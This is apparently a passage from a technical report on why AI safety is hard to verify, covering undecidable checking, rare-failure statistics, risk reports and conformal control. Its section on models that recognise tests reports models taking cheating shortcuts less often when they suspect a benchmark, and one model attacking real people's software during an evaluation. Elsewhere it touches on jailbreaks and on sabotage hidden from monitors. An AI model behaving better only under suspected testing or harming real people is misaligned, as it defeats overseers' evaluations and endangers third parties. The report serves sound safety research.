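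*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who may read the code before deciding whether to run them. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would prove the conjecture. If the search is replaced with any other computation, followed by the forbidden operation, the new program is safe exactly when that computation never finishes. No algorithm can determine for every computation whether it finishes, so none can determine for every such program whether it is safe.

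One can also write a safe program that a particular sound checker fails to clear. The program contains a copy of the checker, searches for evidence that would make the checker clear it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would be unsafe, so a sound checker can never clear it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four real checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

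Safety is not the hardest rule to check. The table shows what a tester could confirm with finite evidence that a machine can verify:

| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

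A record of an AI system's operations can prove a violation if it contains a single forbidden one, but it can't prove that the system's next step will be harmless. If a rule requires the system to answer every request, a missing answer doesn't prove a violation either, because the answer may just be late. Pérez-Acle therefore advises requiring visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can show that the system complied with such a requirement.

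A checker of the kind in the last row, which is always right about a program's first T steps, must itself run for roughly T steps on some programs. One such program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Simulations tested eight checkers, each on a program written to defeat it. Only the checker that ran its program for the full budget was right. In the worst case, inspecting the code beforehand is therefore no faster than running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot do damage.

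### What escapes these theorems

The theorems rule out a single checker that handles every program perfectly, but a developer usually has only one system to check and may choose how to build it. Pérez-Acle lists the conditions under which the impossibility results apply: the programs can express any computation with no limit on running time, the rule being checked concerns their visible behavior, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. Dropping any of these conditions can make an exact answer possible.

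Limiting running time is the easiest way to avoid undecidability. A language model with a limited context that writes an answer of limited length always finishes, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking all its answers. But there are too many cases to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A program with only 300 bits of state can pass through about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and an always-correct checker would have to do a comparable amount of work on some programs of that size. The problem becomes undecidable again if the model can write and run arbitrary programs with no time limit.

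Gumbau Mezquita disputes a 2025 argument by Melo and colleagues that restricting AI systems to finite computations that always halt solves the problem. Checking one finite configuration is possible in principle, though it may take too much computation to be practical. But no algorithm can confirm every safety statement that is true of all finite configurations, and a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for predicting whether a safe system will stay safe after its next modification.

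These points are correct but do not settle the practical question. A developer can require a fresh check of each new version before it runs, or add a fixed component outside the system's control, such as a motor controller that keeps the robot off the carpet no matter how the robot rewrites its planner. Gumbau Mezquita accepts such measures but says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The paper also argues that delegating the check to another AI system fails because the supervisor would have to be just as general. That holds for a supervisor that must judge any system unaided, but if the system must supply a proof of its own safety, a small, simple program can check the proof.

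A checker can also return "unknown". The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel, in effect does this by admitting only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker needs a list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every unsafe one, and it may refuse any program not on the list. Proofs of safety for restricted systems take a similar approach.

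How often this caution prevents a correct verdict depends on the rule and the method. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that could answer "unknown" reached a verdict on safety for 98.2% of them and were never wrong. They reached a verdict on whether a program kept a secret in only 42.6% of the cases with a known answer. A cruder method, which clears only models that contain no forbidden operation, did worse as models grew. In exhaustive tests of small models, it cleared 71.9% of the safe models with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

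Hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. But a capable model trying to get past a checker would not write programs at random, so these rates are weak evidence about code from an untrusted model.

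All of this assumes that somebody has specified the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle stresses that this operation is a defined event, not a model of harm. A developer could not use a perfect checker for "never delete this file" to find out whether a persuasive answer misleads its reader.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, people have to catch its misbehaviour while it is in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers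 expected.

Suppose a model behaves differently in tests and real use only because it suspects a test more often in one than the other. The gap between its rates of misbehaviour in the two settings can then be no larger than the gap between its rates of suspicion. For example, a model that suspects a test in 90% of test sessions and 5% of real sessions could misbehave up to 85 percentage points more often in real use. If it suspected a test in 90% of both, its suspicion would not help it tell them apart. To apply this bound, a developer has to measure how often the model suspects a test in each setting.

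A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a task that tempted it to cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the experimenter added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

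The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. The extra line may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. Both rates come from tests, so neither measures how often the model takes shortcuts in real use. Still, if one sentence can lower the measured rate by 27 points, a tester cannot assume that a test's wording is neutral.

In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or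 even in which direction.

Without such an estimate, the figures are consistent with a wide range of misbehaviour rates. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate without awareness would be 44%, but if awareness changed only harmless details, the rate would still be 1%. A rate of 44% is very unlikely, but the audit scores alone cannot rule it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

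In held-out safety tests, test prompts must come from the same source as real ones, and this has to apply to everything the model sees, including system instructions, tools, file names and formatting. One way to meet this requirement is to test on a random sample of real requests in their original setting, which works for common failures. But ordinary requests seldom give a model a chance to do serious damage, so testers usually have to construct situations where it could. For an agent, they also have to simulate what happens after each action, which gives the model more chances to notice that it is being tested.

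Models can also make the opposite mistake. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which spreads through software that others rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

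## How much testing a bound on rare failures requires

Even if a model behaved the same in tests as in real use, a short test could easily miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. The lowest failure rate a test can establish depends on the number of trials and is simple to calculate.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

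(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is at most ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

The table shows how many trials without a failure each limit on the failure rate requires, and how many failures that limit still allows in a system people use a billion times a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 1,000 |
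| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 1 |

For rare failures, the rule of three, which sets an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. After 4,000 clean trials, it gives a limit of 0.00075, while Hoeffding's margin is 0.019. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it allows for scores that vary widely, whereas scores vary little when the failure rate is close to zero. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. Developers can't avoid this by fixing the fault and keeping the earlier clean trials, because the repaired model is a new system.

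Small experiments establish very little under this rule. The test of high-confidence RLHF would have needed 299 trials without a failure, instead of 30, to show a failure rate below 1%.

The rule also holds only if every failure is noticed. If an automatic judge misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would also produce 3 million false alarms in a test of 3 billion answers, and people would have to check every flagged answer to find any real failures.

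### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Demonstrating that rate by testing would require 1,000 aircraft to fly around the clock for 342 years without such a failure. Any significant change to the software would mean starting the test over.

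Researchers in software reliability have made this argument since at least the early 1990s. A Bayesian version shows that a period without failures is weak evidence of reliability over a much longer one. Suppose an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for 10,000 more, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running for a billion more. An engineer who starts out more optimistic will get a higher probability, but nearly all of the confidence then comes from the starting assumption.

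Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence, such as redundancy and analysis of particular failure modes. If two components fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Testing each component for 300,000 hours could support that claim. But if a shared design error disables both once in a million hours, they fail together at least that often. Two copies of the same program share all their design errors, so a language model that monitors a copy of itself adds less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

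Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once. A system used a billion times a day produces 3 billion answers in three days, so its operator could in principle confirm a failure rate of one in a billion in that time, but only after exposing the public to any failures that occurred. *Epistemic Norms* advises against adopting aviation's figure as a target for alignment. Alignment researchers lack records of past failure rates and well-defined types of failure, and the systems they study keep changing.

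### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Statistics can measure the safety of driverless cars because crashes are common enough to count. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault. The figure for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower.

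The human figure comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The main conclusion does not depend on the correction, because crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent, and Waymo does not adjust those for underreporting.

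The published rates imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. For 183 crashes, the exact method Waymo uses for counts of rare events gives a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. If the human rate is exactly right, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. The intervals are wider for particular types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. An independent study, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found a smaller overall difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles.

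In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles without a crash that caused serious injury or death. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, which is 70% below the human rate of 0.15. Waymo's cars in Atlanta also had no such crash, but they drove only 8.6 million miles. The limit there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record doesn't yet show that the cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

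### What the average leaves out

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had already paused them once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, but the regulator says the company's corrective actions did not stop the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

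These events are consistent with the 82% figure, which covers surface streets. They show that we can learn little from such an average about a situation that is rare or absent in the data. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes a construction closure, and a car has a 1% chance of an injury crash on each of those miles. This would add 0.1 crashes per million miles and raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77. The cars would still have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though they would be extremely dangerous near construction closures.

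The incident near Burlingame also illustrates why trials may not be independent. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so three cars passing safely through one closure would be weaker evidence than three independent trials.

Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who warns that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about the current cars. Waymo acknowledges that it pools many software releases. Splitting the record by release would make the evidence more relevant to the current version, but would leave fewer crashes and miles in each group and widen the intervals.

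### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Several methods for language models try to learn about failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They use more information from each trial than just whether the model failed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the model will respond harmfully to each test prompt. A prompt may get a safe answer in the test and still have a one in a million chance of a harmful one. The paper then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the highest probability should shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

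For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

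In tests of misuse, forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. The method is useful as a warning system, but it gives no guarantee because it has no stated failure probability δ. It also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require a factor of a million.

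### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Estimating the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness. For Olmo 3, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

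To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They draw k answers x₁, …, x_k from this version and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the answer under the real model, and q is its probability under the unsafe model. If the unsafe model answers harmfully half the time and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

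The estimate is correct on average, but it is not an upper limit. Probabilities add up to 1, so a version that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. If the real model's harmful answers include some of the less likely ones, a few hundred samples will probably miss them, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. An upper limit that holds whichever answers are harmful cannot be lower than the 3/n rule gives. Importance sampling does better only to the extent that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real model.

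The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not carry over to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Llama 3.1's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

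Like Jones and colleagues, they also used their estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. Estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the risk in the remaining 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Estimating probabilities as low as one in a billion

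Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead take a model that always picks the most likely word and estimate how often random prompts from a precisely specified source make it produce a particular word. They call this problem low-probability estimation. In small models, they found that searching for prompts that produce the word worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and that both beat ordinary sampling.

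Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested newer methods on words with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their own method, an adaptation of multilevel splitting, divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Start with a large set of random internal activations.
2. Keep those that bring the model closest to producing the target word.
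3. Replace the rest with copies of the ones kept, and vary the copies at random without letting them fall back below the current level.
4. Repeat until the model produces the word, and multiply together the shares kept at each stage.

If a tenth of the activations survive each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

Searching for prompts often finds none that trigger the rarest words and returns an estimate of zero, which would be dangerously reassuring in a safety test. An older method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, turning n activations into n² candidates. Because it treats the two parts as independent, it tends to overestimate the words' probability, especially for the rarest ones. Multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some estimates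 were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a cautious safety audit may do better with the method that overestimates.

These experiments used models with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the model outputting a particular word. To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. A word with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times, so the measured probabilities of the rarest words are uncertain. Nobody could check an estimate for a large model's harmful behaviour this way, because a judge would have to read billions of full answers.

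### Certificates for a stated set of prompts

A certificate has less of this reach, but its bound comes with a stated confidence. The user specifies a source of prompts, draws a sample from it and calculates limits on the share of safe answers. *Lumos* (2025) applies this approach to two small models. It combines each of ten requests with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

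| Model | Average lower limit on safe answers | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39% | 90% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 52% | 76% |

For seven of the ten requests, Qwen3's rate of safe answers had an upper limit of 100% and a lower limit between 54% and 79%. For the other three, the lower limit was 0% and the upper limit was 21%. The certificates can therefore distinguish requests that the model mostly handles safely from those it mostly does not. They cannot show that failures are rare, since even the highest lower limit allows an unsafe answer about one time in five. Raising that limit to 99.9% by plain sampling would take at least 2,995 safe answers in a row for each request. A certificate also does not cover kinds of jailbreak that the specified source does not produce.

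Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, and this limit holds with certainty. Their algorithm explores possible answers word by word, starting with those that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever a checker classifies a partial answer as harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm because the algorithm explores only some of the possible answers.

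In one experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a checker looked for three particular chemicals in its answers. At one randomness setting, the algorithm proved a lower bound of 6 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9%, about 80,000 times higher. The lower bound proves that the model is not perfectly safe, but a claim that it is safe enough depends on the upper bound, which still follows the sampling rule.

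### What developers claim in their risk reports

Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process worked. Developers of frontier models also have to decide before release, but they have no comparable record of the worst outcomes to check their process against.

Anthropic's reports in 2026 described overall risk in words. Early in the year, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, while disclosing errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic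 sees AI risks rising* (2026). Its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The reasoning behind these ratings resembles a safety case more than a statistical test. Anthropic examines each way a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and tests of whether a model can keep secrets or act carefully without being noticed.

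None of these overall ratings gives a numerical bound on the probability of catastrophe, or a confidence level. That is defensible, because a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But it means a reader cannot tell how much more dangerous "low" is than "very low", or how many incidents would show that a rating was wrong.

Developers could quantify parts of the argument. Suppose a company monitors a million independent work sessions and detects no attempted sabotage, and its monitor catches 80% of the attempts that testers plant. The zero-failure rule puts the rate of attempts below 3/(0.8 × 1,000,000), or 3.75 per million sessions. A company that runs a million sessions a day could still have three or four attempts every day. The bound would also be too low if a capable model hid its sabotage better than the testers hid theirs.

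## Limiting a new policy by its distance from a known safe one

Testing a new policy for rare failures takes many trials, but a developer often has records of an older policy that behaved acceptably. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, uses such records to calculate how far a new policy may depart from the old one. The calculation builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on past cases to derive a guarantee about the next case.

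### Conformal prediction

Suppose a model identifies pills from photographs, and a pharmacist wants a short list of names that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. The method has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration cases, which are photographs of pills whose names are known.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the right name fits according to the model, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that name.
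3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the tolerated error rate.
4. For a new photograph, list every name whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states that, in general, the list includes the right name with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The upper limit requires that no scores tie.

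The lower limit requires only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the lists then grow long.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* extends the method from a missing name to any loss with a known maximum B. The operator adjusts a setting λ, with higher values being more cautious. For example, an assistant might attach a confidence to each claim in an answer about medicines and delete the claims below λ. Let the loss Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if a false claim remains in answer i and 0 otherwise. The algorithm picks the smallest λ for which

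(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The average loss on the next case is then at most α. With 999 calibration answers and α = 5%, the chosen setting may leave a false claim in at most 49 of them.

The extra B stands in for the next case's loss, which the operator doesn't know yet. Suppose the operator did know it and picked the smallest setting λ′ at which the n + 1 losses average at most α. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its average loss at λ′ is at most α. Since B is at least as large as the real loss, the algorithm's choice is at least as cautious as λ′. More caution never raises the loss, so the average loss at the algorithm's choice is also at most α.

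Allowing for the unknown case adds only B/(n + 1), or 0.001 in the example, which is also the lowest rate the method can guarantee. A limit of one in a million needs 999,999 calibration cases without a loss. This is about a third of what the zero-failure rule requires, because the limit applies only on average.

### Why more caution must never raise the loss

The last step of the proof fails for some natural measures of harm. Suppose the operator measures harm by the share of remaining claims that are false, and an answer contains a true claim with confidence 0.6 and a false one with confidence 0.8. At λ = 0.5, both claims remain and half are false. At λ = 0.7, only the false claim remains, so the share rises to 100%. At λ = 0.9, no claims remain and the loss is 0.

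When losses can rise and fall like this, the algorithm can choose a setting that only looks safe by chance. If each of a million settings harms a different random half of all cases, about 1,000 of them will appear harmless on ten calibration cases. With a tolerance of 10%, the algorithm would pick one of these, and the average loss on the next case would be 50%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the average loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

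One repair is to replace each case's loss at λ with its worst loss at any setting at least that cautious. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative, since the two-claim answer would count as a total failure even at λ = 0.5. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that averaging over cases before taking the worst value gives a lower curve. Prinster and colleagues do this by starting at the most cautious setting and relaxing it until the estimated average would exceed α. Their bound is α + Kε, where K limits how fast the loss changes with the setting, and ε is how much the chosen setting changes on average when one calibration case is replaced by another.

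*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) derives similar bounds from the algorithm's stability. In an image-labelling test where the model could decline to answer, the estimated correction with 1,000 calibration cases was only 0.006. Without this correction, accuracy was just below the 90% target.

### Putting the limit on the policy

Some losses have no setting to adjust. A laboratory either can or cannot produce a proposed protein, whatever threshold the developer picks. Conformal policy control therefore adjusts how often the system takes each action:

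1. Run the reference policy π₀, record its actions and label the loss Lᵢ of each.
2. Train a new policy π₁ by any method, without using the calibration records.
3. For a limit β, cap the new policy's probabilities at β times those of the reference policy: π_β(a|x) = min(π₁(a|x), β·π₀(a|x)) / ψ. Dividing by ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Give each record the weight wᵢ = π_β(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ), and let w_max be the largest weight that any action could have. The estimated risk is (Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max).
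5. Start with a very small β, which reproduces the reference policy, and raise it until the estimate would exceed α. Keep the last value that passed.

As in importance sampling, a record counts four times if the capped policy takes its action four times as often as the reference policy.

The theorem bounds the average loss of the capped policy by α + max(α, B − α)·ε, where ε is the average relative change in β when one record is replaced by another. If replacing a record moves β from 2 to 3 in one case out of 50 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, ε is 0.01, and a tolerance of 5% gives a guarantee of 5.95%. The theorem requires no separate smoothness assumption, because changing β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%.

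A developer who uses a χ² or KL penalty has to guess how strong to make it. With this method, the developer chooses how much risk to tolerate, and the records determine the limit on the new policy.

### An example with three actions

Suppose an assistant can respond to a question about a medicine in three ways. The developer has 1,000 labelled records of the reference policy.

| Action | Reference policy | New policy | Harmful records |
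|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the person to a pharmacist | 70% | 10% | 0 of 700 |
| Give general information | 25% | 30% | 0 of 250 |
| Recommend a personal dose | 5% | 60% | 10 of 50 |

The reference policy does harm in 1% of cases, and the new one would do so in about 12%. The developer tolerates 5%.

| Limit β | Refer | General information | Personal dose | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.1% |
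| 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 13.0% |

At β = 2, each harmful record has a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the weights of all the records add up to 1,000. The estimated risk is (10 × 4 + 4)/(1,000 + 4), or 4.4%. The next limit in the table fails, so the developer keeps β = 2.

The system enforces the limit by rejection sampling. It drafts a response with the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π₁), drafting again after each rejection. In the example, it accepts every referral and every piece of general information, but only one in six dose recommendations. It accepts half of all drafts, so each response takes two drafts on average.

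The cap alone keeps any action from becoming more than four times as likely as before, which limits harm to 4% by the same argument as for a quantilizer. The labels add information about which changes are dangerous. If the ten harmful records had been referrals instead, the new policy would have passed unchanged, with an estimated risk of 1.3%.

### Results in three experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested the method for non-monotone losses on four sets of medical questions, about 4,850 in all. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each claim with a reference answer. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims was at or below the target for all 20 targets tested between 0.5% and 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two established alternatives, and often many more. The experiment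 is better evidence for the method than for its theorem, because the share of false claims jumps whenever the filter removes a claim, so no moderate K describes it.

The other two experiments tested the cap on policies. In the first, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and made ten further choices, favouring records for which its predictions were uncertain. The experimenters marked unusual records as likely to break a constraint. The cap kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without the cap.

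The last experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial test function scored them or rejected them as infeasible. Without a cap, more than 80% of proposals were soon infeasible. With tolerances above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

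These gains depend on how a violation affects the reward. An infeasible sequence receives no reward, so avoiding it saves a trial. But when a harmful action raises the reward, as a shortcut does in reward hacking, the same cap would lower the measured reward.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute over several rounds. The experiments treated earlier policies as one mixture and estimated the largest weight from samples.

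### Filtering factual errors and harmful answers

Most conformal methods for language models filter what a model has already written. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality (2024) splits an answer into claims, scores each for its risk of being wrong, and keeps those below a calibrated threshold. With probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct.

Deleting claims can leave a text disjointed. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that having a language model repair the text can reintroduce fabricated claims after the step that the guarantee covers. It proposes making the model's more reliable answers more likely instead of editing answers afterwards.

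The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it averages over prompts, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit. If 90% of questions are easy and never produce an error, a 5% overall error rate allows errors on half of the hard questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard method applies a single threshold to all prompts. It considers a different guarantee, that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer, which helps only users who can tell which one is correct.

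*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines a helpful model with a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a person. The helpful model scores a fixed list of possible actions. If the top-scoring action leads every other by more than λ, the system takes it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses from a shortlist of the actions that score within λ of the top. The loss is the guardian's highest score for any action on the full list minus its highest score for any on the shortlist. A few hundred logged examples are enough to calibrate λ. In tests with GPT-4.1 models, the method was more accurate than random routing at the same cost. The guarantee measures loss by the guardian's scores, so it does not cover harm that the guardian fails to recognise.

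Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure loss by human ratings. Their system draws several answers to each prompt and keeps those that an automatic toxicity model scores below a threshold λ. People rate all the candidates for the calibration prompts, and the loss is the worst rating among the answers kept. The method limits the conditional value at risk, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is only asymptotic, as the number of calibration prompts grows. It doesn't depend on the automatic score being accurate, although a bad score makes the system decline more prompts.

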